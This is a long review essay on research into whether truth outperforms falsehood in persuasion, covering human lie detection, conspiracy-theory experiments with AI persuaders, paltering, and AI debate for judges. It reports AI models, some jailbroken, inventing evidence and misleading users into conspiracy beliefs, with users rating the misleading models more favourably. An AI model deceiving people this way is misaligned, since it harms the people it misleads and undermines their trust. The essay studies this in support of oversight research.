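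Reasons seem to persuade listeners more than answers alone do. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that the right answer to a counterintuitive problem spread through large groups when people could discuss the problem. When they could only show one another their answers, the right answer spread little or not at all.

In most of these experiments, everybody wanted the group to get the answer right, whereas a persuader with an assigned side wants to win. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry *Reasoning and Argumentation* concludes that discussion helps when people disagree but have common incentives. However, the experiments in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* replaced discussion of the selection task with competitive auctions, and participants learned as much as they did in ordinary groups. The researchers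 attributed this partly to pooled information and partly to feedback from the payoffs. A judge listening to a persuader usually gets no such feedback before deciding.

### The case that people are too trusting

Listeners do much worse in research on lying. In 2006, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of about 200 studies in which people tried to tell lies from truths without special training or equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They believed 61% of the true statements and 53% of the lies, which gave the truth an advantage of eight points.

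Sperber, Mercier and their colleagues accept that people are bad at reading dishonesty from a speaker's behaviour. Even trained people struggle to tell when three-year-olds are lying. But they think researchers should pay more attention to how people adjust their trust to a speaker's knowledge and motives. Lie-detection experiments usually give judges little of this information, and often no argument to examine. The 54% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well people can find flaws in an argument, though it does suggest that a judge gains little from watching a persuader's face.

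Timothy Levine, who studies deception, explains such results with truth-default theory. He argues that people assume others are honest and don't consider that someone might be lying until something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive, an incoherent story or a warning from someone else. He thinks this is sensible because most statements are honest. If nine statements in ten are true, a listener who believes everything will be right 90% of the time, while one who judged them at the accuracy rates Bond and DePaulo found would be right about 60%.

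Daniel Gilbert had earlier made the stronger claim that people automatically believe whatever they understand and can reject it only afterwards. In his experiments, participants read invented statements about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during a "false" signal tended to remember the statement as true. Sperber and colleagues object that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When Hasson and colleagues used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", participants no longer believed them automatically.

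Sperber and colleagues also ask how people who trust by default could recognise when to doubt unless they were already on the lookout. This is a good objection to the idea that people are not normally vigilant. It has less force against Levine, whose list of what prompts suspicion is much the same as theirs. On both accounts, listeners become suspicious when a story is incoherent or the speaker has a reason to lie. The accounts differ mainly on how much listeners check before that.

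Mercier defended the more optimistic view in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, arguing that people are not gullible and that propaganda and advertising change far fewer minds than their critics suppose. In his view, people who cannot evaluate a message tend to fall back on what they already believe, so they are more likely to be stubborn than gullible.

The effect of repetition is harder to reconcile with this view. People rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen or heard it before, a finding called the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Mercier's allies could reply, as they did to Gilbert, that most of these experiments use trivia nobody cares about. But Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repetition raised ratings even of statements that contradicted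 what participants knew, such as that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots, so people don't always use the knowledge they have to reject a false statement. Since repetition helps true and false statements alike, it is a symmetric weapon in Alexander's sense, and it favours whoever can repeat their claims most often.

### When the listener lacks the knowledge to check

The strongest evidence for vigilance comes from problems that listeners can check once somebody has shown them how. A person who thinks the ball costs 10 cents needs only addition to see that she is wrong. The canoe problem also requires some physics. If she half remembers the physics, a good explanation may bring it back. If she has never learned it, she must take the explanation on trust, and a persuader arguing for the wrong answer can invent a principle that fits it just as well.

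Checking arguments can even lead listeners to the wrong answer. Trouche and colleagues discuss a study in which Levin and Druyan gave schoolchildren a problem that depended on the difference between ordinary speed and angular speed (how fast something turns). The children did worse after discussing it in groups. Trouche and colleagues suggest that, for children who had not learned the distinction, the arguments for the wrong answer may have been more sensible. When Stanovich and West gave adults arguments about problems involving base rates (how common something is to begin with), they found the arguments for the textbook answer no more convincing than those against it. Experts had argued for years over some of those problems.

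A listener who cannot check a claim can still judge it by who is making it. Mercier and Sperber note that when a highly trusted person contradicts us, we often change our belief and keep trusting the person. This is reasonable if the person deserves the trust, but it also lets a persuader with a good record mislead listeners, as the advisers with perfect records did in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues.

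Levine's theory implies that a listener with no grounds for suspicion will usually accept what she hears, while Mercier's implies that she will usually reject anything that doesn't fit her existing views. Neither habit separates true claims from false ones, so when true and false claims are equally common, judges will be about equally accurate whichever theory is right. Rejecting claims protects a listener when most of what she hears is false, although it also makes her miss the true ones. It doesn't help when she has to choose between two answers and can test neither.

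## One persuader arguing for a true or a false claim

A listener who hears only one persuader has to notice for herself what the argument leaves out. Studies of how well true claims do in this situation seem to conflict. Short written messages persuaded readers better when they were truthful than when they were false. AI models that argued for conspiracy theories raised people's belief in them about as much as models that argued against them lowered it. Quiz takers went along with persuaders who argued for the right answer about twice as often as with those who argued for the wrong one, but many quiz takers already knew the answer.

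### Messages based on true or false information

Fay and colleagues wanted to know how true and false messages compare when no social media algorithms or bots are spreading them. *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* (Setionago, 2026) describes their four experiments, which used two games. Writers composed short messages either to convince other people of a claim (the persuasion game) or to attract as much attention as possible (the attention game). For each game, people wrote the messages in one experiment and GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, wrote them in the other.

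The researchers told some writers to use information they believed to be true and others to use information they believed to be false. A third group could write whatever they liked. A large separate group then read the messages, rated their truthfulness, persuasiveness and emotional tone, and said how likely they would be to share them.

Truthful messages did better in all four experiments. Readers rated them as more persuasive and more interesting, and moved further towards believing the claim after reading them. The change in belief matters more, because ratings of persuasiveness are only loosely related to it. False messages often made readers believe the claim less than before. A reader who notices that a reason is false may well conclude that the writer had no better one.

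Fay and colleagues found that persuasion depended mainly on how true a message seemed. If so, a false message that seemed true should have persuaded readers about as well as a true one. The advantage they measured for true messages therefore depends partly on how well their writers could make things up, and neither GPT-3.5 nor the players of an online game were necessarily good at that.

Writers who were free to say anything mostly told the truth. Readers rated their persuasive messages almost as truthful as those of writers told to be accurate. In the attention game, the free writers were a little less truthful, but this didn't make readers more interested or more willing to share.

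The preprint, *Truth Wins*, ended by repeating the claim in its title. In the journal version, the researchers wrote more cautiously that truth "holds a competitive edge". The caution is justified because real liars can use a true fact whenever it helps, but the writers who had to use false information could not.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The conspiracy experiments gave the persuader that option. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), the expanded version of the research, adds a fourth study to the original three, for a total of 3,996 participants. Each participant named a theory and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. The conversations with the AI model typically lasted about five minutes in the first three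 studies and nearly ten in the fourth.

In every study except the third, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence whether it argued for or against a theory. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a model arguing against a theory was nearly always arguing for the true side.

In the first study, the jailbroken GPT-4o raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against one. The difference could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval includes a truth advantage of at most about one point, so the study probably didn't miss a large one. The standard GPT-4o, with its usual safeguards, argued for the theories just as readily. It raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9, and the confidence interval includes a truth advantage of up to 3.6 points.

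The fourth study used some of the most advanced models available at the time. The table shows results for three of them and for GPT-4o. Its last column gives the share of claims that the fact-checker rated false among those the model made in favour of a theory.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
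| GPT-4o, jailbroken | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

Claude moved people further towards the theories than away from them, while Gemini did the opposite. The newer models were generally more persuasive than GPT-4o in both directions, but they were not consistently more persuasive when arguing for the truth than against it.

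Unlike the other three models, GPT-5.2 argued for a theory in only 21.4% of the conversations where the researchers told it to. In most of the others, it argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points on average. This produces a very large truth advantage, but only because GPT-5.2 usually would not defend the false side. Participants had no better judgment when they talked to GPT-5.2 than when they talked to Grok.

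Arguments for and against a theory also moved belief in different ways, which the average changes don't show. In the first study, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguments for a theory more often persuaded people that it might have some merit, while arguments against led a smaller number to give it up more completely. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. The scale could explain some of the difference, though, because someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40, and the average starting point was 55.

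Participants also rated the AI that misled them by arguing for a conspiracy theory more favorably. In the first study, they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5 for strength, compared with 3.84 for the AI that argued against the theory. They said it was more informative and less adversarial, but thought the two were about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose in both groups, and slightly more among people who heard the case for a conspiracy.

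This makes sense because the researchers chose participants who already found the theory partly credible. An AI that supported the theory was agreeing with them, while one that attacked it was telling them they had been fooled. If the participants had been rating conversations to train a model, the misleading ones would have earned higher scores. But the preference may not hold for every model. When the researchers pooled, across all four studies, the conversations in which the model had argued as instructed, participants rated the AI higher when it argued against the theory, which is hard to reconcile with the results of the first two studies.

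### Correction and sharing

Before participants in the pro-conspiracy groups left, the researchers told them that the AI had probably used false information. An AI then rebutted the false claims in a new conversation. One participant in the second study was initially 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. This confidence rose to 99% after the conversation with GPT-4o and fell to 10% after the correction.

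The average effect was smaller but in the same direction. In the first study, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the fourth study, people who had heard the case against their theory also received the correction, and their belief stayed at its lower level. A second conversation aimed at false claims therefore favoured the truth, even though the first had not.

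These corrections took place under very good conditions. They came right after the misleading conversation, addressed what the AI had said, and followed an admission that the AI had probably deceived the participant. Outside an experiment, someone convinced by an AI model in a private conversation may never learn that anything needs correcting.

The fourth study also found a clear truth advantage in what people were willing to post publicly. Participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. Arguments for the theory had much less effect. Claude and Grok each increased the share willing to post in favour of the theory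 by less than nine points, and neither increase was statistically significant.

Arguments against a theory had a bigger effect on posting than arguments for it, even among people whose beliefs had not moved in the AI's direction. Costello and colleagues think people may be more careful when others can see them, because sharing something false can damage their reputation. If so, a person could come to believe a conspiracy theory without becoming much more likely to spread it.

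In the experiments by Fay and colleagues, people were also more willing to share truthful messages, but mainly because they aroused positive emotion or gave people something to talk about. The two studies measured different things. Writing your own post about a conspiracy is more of a commitment than passing on a pleasant message, so concern for reputation probably matters more for the post. Both studies asked people what they would share and did not observe what they actually shared.

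### Paltering

In their third study, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. Its arguments against conspiracy theories lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before, but its arguments for them now raised belief by only 4.6 points.

This happened partly because the model did not argue for the theory in 14.8% of the pro-conspiracy conversations, even though it had been told to. It often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. If the model had been as persuasive as before in the other conversations, the average increase in belief would have dropped from 11.9 points to about 8. It dropped to 4.6, so these failures explain only about half of the change, and weaker arguments explain the rest.

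When the model did argue for a theory with accurate information, it kept about 64% of its earlier effect. The researchers then compared these conversations with similar ones in which it had argued against a theory, and found a truth advantage of 3.1 points, with a confidence interval from almost zero to about six points. They had not planned this comparison in advance.

Even when GPT-4o was free to lie, most of what it said in favour of conspiracy theories was accurate. The quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 10.7 points in the first study, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. The researchers didn't assign those conversations to be accurate, so they may have concerned theories with more real evidence behind them. Still, the model evidently didn't need many false statements to mislead people.

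Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering. The case for "up" in the canoe puzzle is an example. The adviser tells the listener true things about the rock but leaves out that the canoe floats higher without it. Checking each statement separately would not reveal the omission.

Costello and colleagues distinguish an argument's local truth (whether each of its statements is true) from its global truth (whether its conclusion is true). Fact-checkers mostly check local truth, and so does a listener who compares each new statement with what she already knows. To catch paltering, which misleads with true statements, she needs to think of the missing fact herself or hear it from someone else.

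Lying may be no more effective than misleading people with selected facts. Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025), in *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, had AI models write articles that presented a subject positively or negatively. Some articles used a one-sided selection of true statements from mainstream media, while others exaggerated or made things up. The lies had a large effect on readers' feelings and opinions, but no larger than that of the selected facts.

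The conspiracy experiments suggest that making up claims does help, since GPT-4o lost about a third of its effect without made-up claims, even when it argued as instructed. The difference may come from the subject matter. A persuader can probably find enough true statements to make something in the news look bad. True statements that make a false conspiracy theory look good are probably harder to find, so inventing some helps more.

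### Quiz questions with money at stake

Arguments for false conspiracy theories may work about as well as arguments against them, but a quiz experiment seems to give the opposite result. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people answered ten questions with two possible answers each, either alone or while chatting with a persuader. The persuader was either another person or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers could earn money for correct answers, and human persuaders could earn money for getting quiz takers to choose the answers they argued for.

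Quiz takers chose the right answer 88.6% of the time when Claude argued for it, and a wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for that instead. For human persuaders, the rates were 85.1% and 35.4%. Subtracting one rate from the other gives a truth advantage of about 43 points for Claude and 50 for people, far larger than any in the conspiracy experiments.

Most of this gap reflects what people already knew. Quiz takers working alone got 70.2% of the questions right, which would produce a 40-point gap even if everyone ignored the persuader. Subtracting that leaves about 3 points for Claude and 9 for human persuaders.

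The researchers also measured how much the persuaders changed judge accuracy, and on this measure the advantage of true claims disappeared. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders changed it by 7.8 points in each direction.

When a persuader is right, quiz takers who choose its answer are also correct, so the agreement and accuracy figures should match more closely. Quiz takers agreed with Claude's right answers 88.6% of the time, but their accuracy was 82.4%. A truth advantage of a few points in these results is therefore too uncertain to mean much.

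As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, accuracy started at about 70%, so it also had more room to fall than to rise. The increases were larger than the decreases as a share of the answers that could change. Claude's 12.2-point increase equals 41% of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong, while its 15.1-point decrease equals 22% of those that would have been right. For human persuaders, the figures are 26% and 11%. If persuaders didn't drive anybody away from the side they were defending, they were about twice as likely to talk someone out of a wrong answer as out of a right one.

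Whether this is a truth advantage depends on why people with right answers kept them. Some may have found the flaw in the persuader's argument. Others may have been sure of a fact, such as the answer to a trivia question, and would have rejected any argument against it. A third comparison, by change in odds, shows effects of about equal size. Claude roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer when it argued for the truth and roughly halved them when it argued against it.

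In a second study with the AI model DeepSeek v3, people working alone were right 75.3% of the time. Arguments for right answers raised accuracy by 8.3 points, and arguments for wrong answers lowered it by 17.5 points. False arguments also had the larger effect on the odds of a correct answer, lowering them by a factor of about 2.2, while true arguments raised them by a factor of about 1.7. But true arguments changed a larger share of the answers they opposed, 34% compared with 23%.

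The researchers looked for features of the messages that might explain why Claude was more persuasive than people. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while people wrote 14. It also used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely", and persuaders who used more of these words tended to be more successful. The analysis only counted words, so the counts may be a proxy for something else about Claude's style. But if a confident tone does persuade people, it is another technique that works as well for false claims as for true ones.

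Quiz takers became harder for Claude to mislead as the quiz went on. When it argued for a wrong answer, its success rate fell by 1.6 percentage points with each question, or about 14 points by the tenth. When it argued for a right answer, the decline was small enough to be due to chance. Human persuaders' success rate stayed steady throughout.

One likely reason is that quiz takers sometimes knew that Claude was wrong. After they rejected one of its false arguments and stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Spotting an error on one question evidently made them trust Claude less on others. People who can't check any of the questions would not get this warning.

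### Does being free to invent evidence cancel the advantage?

True claims usually have more real evidence behind them than false ones. A persuader who is free to invent evidence can make up for this if the listener can't tell what is invented. This would explain why the standard GPT-4o was about equally persuasive for and against conspiracy theories when it was allowed to lie. It would also explain why telling it to be accurate weakened its case for the theories but had little effect on its case against them, where it had plenty of real evidence and less need to invent any.

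The comparison is imperfect because the second and third studies used separate groups of people. The average age was 59 in one group and 48 in the other. However, Costello and colleagues found no reliable link between age and how easily the AI models persuaded people, so age probably doesn't explain the result.

Once a persuader has enough convincing evidence, inventing more may add little. When arguing for conspiracy theories, Gemini made false claims more than twice as often as Claude but raised belief less. This shows that a persuader who lies more is not always more persuasive. Comparing only three models can't show how much invented evidence adds to persuasion, because they differ in many other ways, including how often they agreed to make the case at all.

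A persuader who can choose between true and false statements can use whichever is more convincing, so having more choice should not hurt her if she knows her audience. In the experiments by Fay and colleagues, writers could invent anything they wanted, and false messages still did worse. This result is consistent with that, because the writers of false messages had to use false information and leave out all the true information that would have helped.

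The unconstrained writers had a choice closer to GPT-4o's, but they mostly told the truth. They may have disliked lying, or assumed that true information would be more persuasive. Either way, we can learn little from their messages about how well people can persuade when they deliberately mix facts with made-up claims.

The two groups of researchers also varied different kinds of truth. Fay and colleagues varied the information that writers used to support a claim, which is close to local truth. Costello and colleagues varied which side the AI model defended, and so whether its conclusion was true. The finding that false evidence tends to weaken an argument is consistent with the finding that a capable persuader can argue well for a false conclusion, since that persuader can rely mainly on true statements and invent only what is missing.

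Researchers could test this explanation directly by giving writers true and false claims to defend and randomly assigning them to use only true information, only false information, or any mixture. If the explanation is right, true claims should have a clear advantage when all writers must be accurate, and a much smaller one when they can mix true and false information. Both advantages should be larger when readers know enough to recognise made-up information.

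Existing studies suggest that what the listener already knows matters. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers could often recognise a wrong answer, while Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues. Political questions often have no agreed answer for the listener to know. When Jones and colleagues combined their experiments, they found a truth advantage only among people who had been very confident before the conversation.

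## How the judge's prior beliefs change the result

Jones and colleagues combined four experiments with seemingly conflicting results. True claims did no better than false ones in two of them, and much better in another. One important difference between the experiments was how sure the judges were about the questions they discussed.

Each participant first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. The main tests in the first two experiments used the last conversation, for which the researchers picked a question the participant was unsure about. Average confidence in the original answer was 21% in the first experiment and 23% in the second, but 90% in the fourth.

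### Unsure and confident judges

Before analysing the first experiment, the researchers registered a prediction that the AI adviser would persuade more people when it argued for true answers. It persuaded 76% of judges when its answer was true and 82% when it was false. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support the prediction. Judges chose the right answer to these questions 51% of the time before the conversation and 47% afterwards. The second experiment, in which nobody told the judges the correct answers between conversations, found no advantage for true answers in the last conversation either.

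In the fourth experiment, where judges were confident, the truth advantage was 32 points for human persuaders and 15 points for the AI model. The advantage for human persuaders is very unlikely to be due to chance. The advantage for the AI model is less certain, since one that large would turn up about 6% of the time if truth made no difference. The difference between the two advantages was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that truth helps human persuaders more than AI models.

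Other things besides confidence changed between the experiments. In the fourth, the researchers used GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.5 and recruited adults online instead of psychology students. They also dropped six questions on which the earlier model had most often conceded. Those questions probably involved some of the hardest falsehoods to defend, so dropping them would tend to reduce the truth advantage.

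To study confidence more directly, Jones and colleagues combined 677 conversations in which an AI model disagreed with the judge. The AI won 81% of the conversations in which it argued for the truth and 71% of those in which it argued for a falsehood. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated this gap at about 1 percentage point for judges who had been 50% confident and 17 points for those who had been 90% confident.

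The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and they did not assign confidence at random, so confident people may have differed in other ways. But conversations in which the AI model gave up its assigned side don't explain the pattern. When the researchers removed them, the overall gap became slightly less certain, while the link with confidence became stronger.

The link with confidence may also explain why Costello and colleagues found so little truth advantage when GPT-4o was free to lie. They kept only people who were unsure, meaning those who gave their theory a 25% to 75% chance of being true. On the scale that Jones and colleagues used, where 0% confidence means a pure guess between two answers, these people were at most 50% confident.

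Confident judges seem to have resisted false claims because they could compare the arguments with what they already believed, not simply because they knew the answers. When judges were given only a hint, with no argument to examine, even very confident ones were no more likely to accept a true hint than a false one. So without an argument, people who were right held their answers no more firmly than people who were wrong.

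### When the confident judge is wrong

Being sure of an answer may protect people from arguments for false claims, but only if their answer is right. Participants gave just 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence. Of those answers, 55% were right, only slightly more than the roughly 49% of all answers that were right in the first two experiments.

Suppose an AI adviser disagrees with 100 judges who are each 90% confident in their answers, and 55 of them are right and 45 are wrong. The statistical model predicts that the adviser will talk 60% of the judges who are right out of their answer, leaving 22, and will persuade 77% of those who are wrong, adding about 35. About 68 judges would change their minds, but the number with the right answer would rise only from 55 to 57. A 17-point truth advantage would therefore improve accuracy by only two percentage points.

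The 45% figure is probably too high for confident beliefs in general, because the researchers chose questions that people often get wrong. A persuasive adviser can mislead more judges when the questions are easier. If 90 of the 100 judges had started with the right answer, the adviser would have argued for the false answer nine times out of ten. At the same rates, only 44 judges would have been right at the end, even though the truth advantage would have been just as large.

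The advantage came mostly from judges who had been right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the predicted chance of talking them out of their answer fell from 82% to 60%. For judges who had been wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%, so confidence protected right answers much more than wrong ones. One possible reason is that confident people who are right often know why, while those who are wrong may be relying on an intuition that a good explanation can overturn.

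Jones and colleagues asked participants to rate their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. Participants who rated themselves higher were more accurate at the start, but no better at resisting persuasion. Self-rated expertise is a rough measure, though, and may be a poor guide to whether someone knows the particular fact that exposes a false argument. People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, although the effect was small.

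Judges sometimes abandoned correct answers they held with great confidence. In the last conversation of the third experiment, the AI model argued for the wrong answer to the question that each judge had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. It persuaded 42% of the judges, while bare hints persuaded 17%. It still persuaded 21% of the judges who had already learned that it had argued for a wrong answer in all four earlier conversations.

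Judges who resisted an adviser's false claims did not seem to trust that adviser less afterward. In the third experiment, judges who never learned the correct answers went along with false claims much less often than true ones in the first four conversations. In the fifth, an adviser that had been wrong every time persuaded 48% of them, and one that had been right every time persuaded 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. The quiz takers studied by Liu and colleagues did become warier of Claude after rejecting a false argument, perhaps because the money at stake gave them more reason to keep track. Jones and colleagues suggest that their judges were confident enough to keep an answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

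### Judges who start from the wrong general view

Besides confidence in a particular answer, a judge may hold a general view, such as distrust of public health advice, that affects how she assesses many separate claims. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using claims about COVID-19 that other researchers had checked against scientific papers. They recruited 34 people whose views matched the scientific consensus and 34 who were sceptical of it. Each person judged several claims as true or false, before and after a consultancy or a debate. In both formats, GPT-4o argued and the judge could ask questions.

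The researchers report that debate beat consultancy by 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics. The gap differed mainly because the two groups responded differently to consultancy, in which a single persuader addresses the judge. Consultancy lowered the accuracy of mainstream judges from 63.4% to 55.9% and raised that of sceptics from 59.3% to 64.3%. Debate improved the accuracy of both groups by about 7 points, from 64.2% to 71.1% for mainstream judges and from 62.0% to 69.0% for sceptics.

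It is unclear whether mainstream and sceptical judges differ in this way. The interaction between belief and set-up did not reach statistical significance, and the 896 sessions came from only 68 people. The researchers say in the text that the 4.7-point gap for sceptics could be due to chance, but a figure caption gives a much stronger result for the same comparison. They tested claims about climate change only with AI judges, so the human results cover only COVID-19.

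*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used subjects on which people were unlikely to have strong opinions, such as supersonic aircraft, black holes and quantum computers. Judges first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that people have built aircraft that can fly faster than sound, or that they haven't. They then chose between two more specific statements. A judge who thinks nobody has built a supersonic aircraft is likely to reject the true claim that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. About half of the judges started with a mistaken general belief.

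The study included 507 people in five experiments, but its main comparison uses far fewer. Among the 92 judges who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who talked to a single persuader, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group had more room to improve because it started lower. Its final accuracy was about nine points higher than the single-persuader group's, and with groups this small, that difference could easily be due to chance.

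Judges with mistaken general beliefs improved the most after a debate, with accuracy rising from 20.0% to 44.4%, while judges with correct beliefs went from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change is statistically significant on its own, but the mistaken judges did not become more entrenched after reading a case against their view. More than half of them still chose the wrong answer, which may be due as much to how far their beliefs were from the correct answer as to how they treated the arguments.

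The final accuracy figures don't show how debate changed judges' answers. The table, based on both studies' published results, shows how often judges gave up a right answer and how often they corrected a wrong one.

| Study and set-up | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges, consultancy | 36% | 42% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges, debate | 13% | 43% |
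| Carro and colleagues, all judges, consultancy | 44% | 41% |
| Carro and colleagues, all judges, debate | 11% | 35% |

In both studies, judges corrected wrong answers about as often in consultancy as in debate. An opponent mainly stopped judges from giving up right answers. This may also explain why debate had a smaller lead over consultancy among the COVID-19 sceptics. They gave up only 25% of their right answers in consultancy, so there were fewer of these losses for an opponent to prevent.

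A single persuader can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In the consultancy condition of Carro and colleagues, where judges heard only one persuader, average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. Rahman and colleagues measured how well confidence matched accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives a claim and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after hearing one persuader they did worse than if they had always said 50%.

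Debate seems to help unsure judges, for whom Jones and colleagues found almost no truth advantage. Rahman and colleagues found that judges whose initial confidence was 40% or less gave up 41% of their right answers after a consultancy, compared with 12% after a debate. Carro and colleagues also found that less confident judges gained slightly more from debate, though the difference could be due to chance. This may be because unsure judges need an opponent to show them the weak point in a false argument, while confident judges can find it themselves.

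Carro and colleagues write that incorrect positions may be more persuasive than correct ones, based on panels of AI judges. The judges were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, to which the researchers had assigned correct or mistaken general beliefs. In panels of three, a judge who was right but outnumbered gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while one who was wrong and outnumbered adopted it 17.7% of the time. After the researchers accounted for the judges' confidence, the difference could have been due to chance. In panels that mixed different AI models, outnumbered judges who were wrong changed their minds more often than those who were right.

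The human panels showed no such effect. When people discussed a debate in groups of two to four, their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before to 62.2% after.

AI judges told to hold a belief may also be poor substitutes for people who actually hold it. Debate raised the accuracy of people with mistaken general beliefs, but it lowered the accuracy of copies of Claude assigned similar beliefs from 13.1% to 8.1%. The copies may simply have been following their instructions, which told them to answer from the assigned point of view but also to reconsider it if they heard strong reasons.

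### True claims that offend the judge's group

Beliefs about gun control or vaccination can affect a person's standing in a political, religious or social group much more than beliefs about whether supersonic aircraft exist. A claim is identity-congruent if it fits what the judge's group tends to believe, and incongruent if it conflicts with those beliefs. A true but incongruent claim could be hard to argue for even if the evidence is excellent.

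The legal scholar Dan Kahan thinks people often reason in ways that protect their place in a social group, which he calls identity-protective cognition. It is a form of motivated reasoning, in which people look for ways to reach a conclusion they want. One voter's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but it may strongly affect how her friends treat her. On this view, she has more to gain from agreeing with them than from being right.

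Kahan tested this with Ellen Peters, Erica Dawson and Paul Slovic in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. In one version of the experiment, participants saw invented results from a skin cream trial. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream appears to do harm, since 75% of the users improved, compared with 84% of the others. But many people conclude that it works, because 223 is by far the largest number.

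Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On the handgun problem, their skill helped mostly when the correct answer suited their politics, so liberals and conservatives who were good with numbers disagreed more than those who were not. If the most skilled reasoners use their skill to defend their group's views, a sound argument for an unwelcome truth may fail with the people best able to understand it. Attempts to replicate the result about skill have had mixed success.

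A Bayesian account explains much of the same behaviour without assuming that people are protecting anything. In Bayesian reasoning, a judge multiplies the odds she gives a claim by a likelihood ratio, which says how many times more likely she would be to hear this argument if the claim were true than if it were false:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a judge is 90% sure that a handgun ban reduces crime, and a speaker tells her it doesn't. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the speaker knows the truth and reports it, and a 50% chance that he chose his side by tossing a coin. If the ban works, she would hear "it doesn't" a quarter of the time. If it doesn't work, she would hear this three quarters of the time. Her odds that the ban works should fall from 9:1 to 3:1, or from 90% to 75%.

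By the same reasoning, she should also trust the speaker less, lowering the chance that he is reliable from 50% to about 17%. Another judge, who began only 10% sure that the ban works, should now put that chance at 64%. The two judges would rate the same speaker very differently, as supporters and opponents of the death penalty did with the studies that Lord and colleagues showed them. Yet both would have moved towards what he said, and neither would have reasoned badly.

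The psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue that this makes many experiments on political motivated reasoning hard to interpret. People in different parties usually differ in their prior beliefs about the facts as well as their loyalties, and either difference could explain why they respond differently to the same evidence. In *Bayesian or Biased?*, the researchers measured what Americans believed about disputed political facts before and after receiving an informative but not fully reliable hint. They then compared the answers with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. People who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the ideal, and the researchers found little evidence that analytic thinking increased political bias.

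The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in his 2022 book *Persuasion in Parallel* that when people on opposite sides of a political question receive the same information, both sides tend to shift their views in the direction it supports, and by similar amounts. They still disagree afterwards because they began far apart. He and Andrew Guess had earlier repeated the death penalty experiment with a control group and found no sign that evidence against people's views made them hold those views more strongly.

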